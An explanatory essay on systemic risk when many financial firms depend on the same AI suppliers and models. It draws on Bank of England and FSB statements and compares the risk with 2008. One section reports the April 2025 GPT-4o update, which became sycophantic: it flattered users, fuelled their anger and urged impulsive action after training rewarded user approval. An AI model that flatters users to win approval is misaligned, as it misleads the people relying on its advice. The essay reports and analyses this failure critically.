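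In the 2026 survey, outside suppliers provided 53 percent of firms' most important AI systems, according to Wraight's *Third-party AI reaches 53% of high-materiality systems at UK financial firms* (2026). *Three Concerns About AI Trading* (2026), from the Chinese news site ifeng, reports that three companies accounted for 79 percent of the cloud and computing relationships that firms reported. Only 24 percent of firms said they understood their suppliers' systems deeply, and 81 percent relied mainly on the suppliers' assurances about safety. About 100 firms completed the survey, and nobody checked their answers.

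These figures measure dependence on companies, and firms can depend on the same company without making the same decisions. Two banks may use OpenAI's models, one to summarise meetings and the other to write code. An outage would affect both banks, but a flaw in how the models judge borrowers would not, because neither bank uses them for lending.

### The update that made ChatGPT flatter its users

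In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model most people used in ChatGPT. About 500 million people used ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The new version flattered users, agreed with their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse, behaviour that AI researchers call sycophancy.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes what went wrong. In one stage of training, a model writes responses, several reward signals score them, and the training makes high-scoring responses more likely. The update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT, and people sometimes prefer answers that agree with them. OpenAI believes that this signal and other changes, each of which had looked beneficial on its own, together weakened the main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check.

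Before the launch, the new version generally did well in OpenAI's automated tests, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers said its behaviour "felt" slightly off. They were worried about its tone and style but did not explicitly mention sycophancy. Staff had been discussing that risk for some time, but the launch process did not include a test for it. OpenAI chose not to hold back the update because of the testers' impressions alone, and later admitted that this was the wrong decision.

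The rollout began on Thursday, April 24, and finished the next day. By Sunday, users' reactions and OpenAI's own data had made the problem clear. That night the company changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the harm, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. It promised to test for sycophancy in future and to block a launch if the model behaved badly, even if the metrics looked good.

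Sycophancy was clearly an unexamined risk, though the testers' unease was too vague to count as a dismissed warning. OpenAI's published rules for its models discouraged sycophancy, and the company could have tested for it. The trial with users was a poor safeguard because it measured whether people liked the model, which is what the training had just rewarded. Dung and Mai (2025) make this point more generally. AI developers increasingly combine protections in the hope that one will work if another fails, but this depends on the protections not failing in the same situations.

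### What financial authorities have said

The Bank of England warned in *Financial Stability in Focus* (2025) that many lenders might use AI models built on the same components or data. One unnoticed error could then make them all misjudge the same risks and lend to the wrong borrowers. The Bank compared this with 2008, when firms collectively mispriced risk. It also warned that traders with similar models might take similar positions and sell together in a crisis. But it thought AI could also help firms manage risk better, which would make forced sales less likely.

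The Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates the work of national financial authorities, warned in 2024 that similar training data and model designs could lead to correlated outputs. In its 2025 report, *Monitoring Adoption of Artificial Intelligence and Related Vulnerabilities in the Financial Sector*, the FSB acknowledged that there was still little evidence of such correlation affecting markets.

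The lack of evidence is only mildly reassuring, because few authorities were looking for it. The FSB received 28 responses to a survey of its members. Only a few respondents collected data on whether AI was making markets move together. Fewer than half collected any data on AI annually, and none did so more often. The FSB had no direct measure of how firms' models interact, so it suggested substitutes, such as counting how many firms use each popular model. It also cited a study by Qiang Cheng, Pengkai Lin and Yue Zhao, which found that trading volumes and price swings were linked to ChatGPT outages. This suggests that many investors were already using ChatGPT to trade, but not that it led them to make the same trades.

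Official concern grew during 2026. A committee of MPs had accused the Bank of England of waiting to see what happened. In April, the Bank's deputy governor, Sarah Breeden, rejected the charge in *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services* (Breeden, 2026). She wrote that firms did not yet use advanced AI in ways that threatened the whole system, but that the risk could rise rapidly. The Bank was working on simulations to find out when AI trading agents might herd. The MPs also wanted the government to designate the main AI and cloud companies as critical suppliers by the end of the year, which would let regulators oversee their services to banks. The government had not designated any by April.

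By the end of June, Breeden had said that the Bank's rules "were not built to contemplate autonomous agents", as quoted in teiss' *Bank of England sees growing risks to financial stability from AI*. In November, the Bank of England warned in its *Financial Stability Report* (2026) that AI was connecting financial firms more closely through common technologies and suppliers. Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026) reports that the Bank also examined what might happen when many AI agents respond to similar information.

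Most firms still limit what AI can do on its own. In the 2026 British survey, 80 percent of firms had deployed AI agents, but only 2 percent gave them much autonomy, and fewer than 10 percent expected agents to carry out trades within a year.

### Where the comparison with 2008 holds

Gary Gensler, who later chaired the Securities and Exchange Commission, and Lily Bailey connected shared AI models with financial crises before the Bank of England did. They warned in 2020 that wide use of deep learning, the technique behind today's AI models, could make financial firms more uniform and the system more fragile. The economists Jón Daníelsson and Andreas Uthemann have argued that AI could speed up crises that still have familiar causes, such as heavy borrowing and a rush to sell. The comparison can be tested against four features of the 2008 crisis.

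Mortgage analysts had little data from bad times, because their records came mostly from years of rising house prices. The Bank of England thinks AI models may have a similar weakness and may not respond well to unprecedented shocks. Frequent updates add to the problem. OpenAI made five major updates to GPT-4o in about a year, so a typical version was in use for only a few months and may never have been used in a crisis. Language models have one advantage over the mortgage databases, since their training text includes accounts of many past crashes, but a model that can describe a panic accurately may still give bad advice during one.

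OpenAI's 76 percent share of financial firms is only partly comparable to the position of Moody's and S&P, which each rated most CDOs. The agencies' ratings all fed into the same decision, whether to buy a bond, and capital rules rewarded banks for relying on them. Financial firms use language models for many tasks, and most can switch between several suppliers. The comparison would be much closer if most lenders used one model to approve loans.

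**Incentives to discount warnings.** Rating agencies stood to lose fees if they became stricter, and an AI company may lose users if it delays a popular update. But feedback is faster in AI. ChatGPT's users saw the flattery and reacted within days, whereas investors could hold a bad CDO for a year or more before it missed a payment. A bank's customers may not notice a faulty model as quickly, because a rejected applicant rarely learns what another lender's model would have decided. Competition also discourages caution, as in the hiring example, where each firm does better by adopting the shared algorithm even though both end up worse off when both adopt it.

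**Unknown exposures.** In 2007 lenders could not tell who would bear the mortgage losses. Today a bank may not know which AI models its suppliers use, and the Financial Stability Board (FSB) found it hard to judge how critical any one AI service was. An AI company is in a position a little like AIG's, since it can tell how many customers rely on it and the customers cannot. But AIG knew what it had promised to pay, while an AI company may not know which of its customers' decisions depend on its model.

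Members of the Bank of England's AI Consortium, a group of industry and academic experts, discussed this problem in June. According to the Bank's *Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes* (2026), they expected the effects of an outage to spread within minutes, but thought correlated errors might build up slowly and become visible only when someone compared firms. They suggested that supervisors ask whether the whole system can detect and contain AI failures, as well as whether each firm uses AI safely.

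Mortgage losses became a panic in 2008 because firms had bought mortgage securities with short-term loans. Most uses of AI don't involve this kind of borrowing. A chatbot that gives the same bad advice to a million people, for example, does not trigger margin calls. Trading is the exception. The Bank of England reported in November 2026 that hedge funds were borrowing heavily to follow similar strategies in several countries' government bond markets, and that their sales had probably helped push up French borrowing costs. AI that made these funds more alike would add to this existing danger.

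### Where it breaks down

AI models can be tested for shared mistakes under conditions that have not occurred. A supervisor could write 10,000 loan applications, including some set in a deep recession, give them to every bank's system and count how often the systems made the same mistake. Nobody could rerun the American housing market with falling prices to see which securities failed together. The closest equivalent for ABS CDOs was a drilldown to the underlying loans, which people in the industry considered impractical.

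Even if a model makes no serious errors in 10,000 randomly chosen test cases, a tester can be 95 percent confident only that its error rate is below about 0.03 percent. If 500 million users each asked one question, that would still allow up to 150,000 serious errors. The calculation also assumes that the test cases resemble real ones. OpenAI could have tested GPT-4o for sycophancy before the launch, but it did not include such cases.

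A shared fault is also easier to repair. OpenAI restored the old version of GPT-4o for everyone within about five days of starting the rollout, while banks in 2007 had no way to recall a bad mortgage. But the ability to change a model everywhere at once also spread the fault. In July 2024, a flawed update from the security company CrowdStrike similarly disrupted computers around the world and some banking and payment services. Repairing a model also does not undo loans already made or trades already completed. And a company cannot recall open-weight models once users have downloaded them to run on their own computers.

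The third difference is that no market price shows how much people trust a particular AI model's judgement, which makes AI failures harder to spot. By the end of February 2007, anyone could see from the ABX index that investors doubted subprime securities. An AI company's share price reflects its expected profits, which might keep rising while its model makes a rare but serious mistake. Supervisors therefore have to rely on tests, complaints and incident reports, and the AI Consortium's members wanted firms to report incidents in a more standard way. But the falling ABX also frightened lenders and helped start the run, so the lack of a similar price for AI models removes one way for panic to spread.

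### The case for one well-tested model

Replacing one good model with many weak ones would make mistakes less correlated but more frequent. Suppose ten banks each use their own model, and each model has an independent 2 percent chance of a serious failure in a given year. The banks could instead pool their testing budgets and share one model with a 0.5 percent chance of failure.

| Outcome in a year | Ten separate models | One shared model |
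|---|---|---|
| At least one bank has a failure | 18% | 0.5% |
| Average number of banks affected | 0.2 | 0.05 |
| All ten banks fail together | Almost never | 0.5% |

The shared model is the better choice unless ten failures at once are more than four times as harmful as ten failures at different times. Simultaneous failures are probably not that much worse in customer service, but they could be in lending or trading, because a borrower whom one bank wrongly rejects needs to be able to try another, and a fund that has to sell needs someone else to buy.

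The 0.5 percent figure is the weak point. If the shared model is in fact no safer than the separate ones, sharing it leaves the average number of failures unchanged and makes them all happen at once. Investors in AAA tranches made a similar mistake when they accepted a very low risk estimate that nobody had tested against a national fall in house prices. Firms that share a model therefore need stronger evidence about rare failures than firms that use their own.

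They can also make a joint failure less harmful by keeping an alternative ready. A bank that can switch to another company's model, or back to its own staff, within an hour can use the better, shared model most of the time and keep working when it fails. This protects well against outages, which everyone notices. It protects much less against a subtle error in judging borrowers, because a bank has no reason to switch until someone finds the error, and the second model may make the same error.
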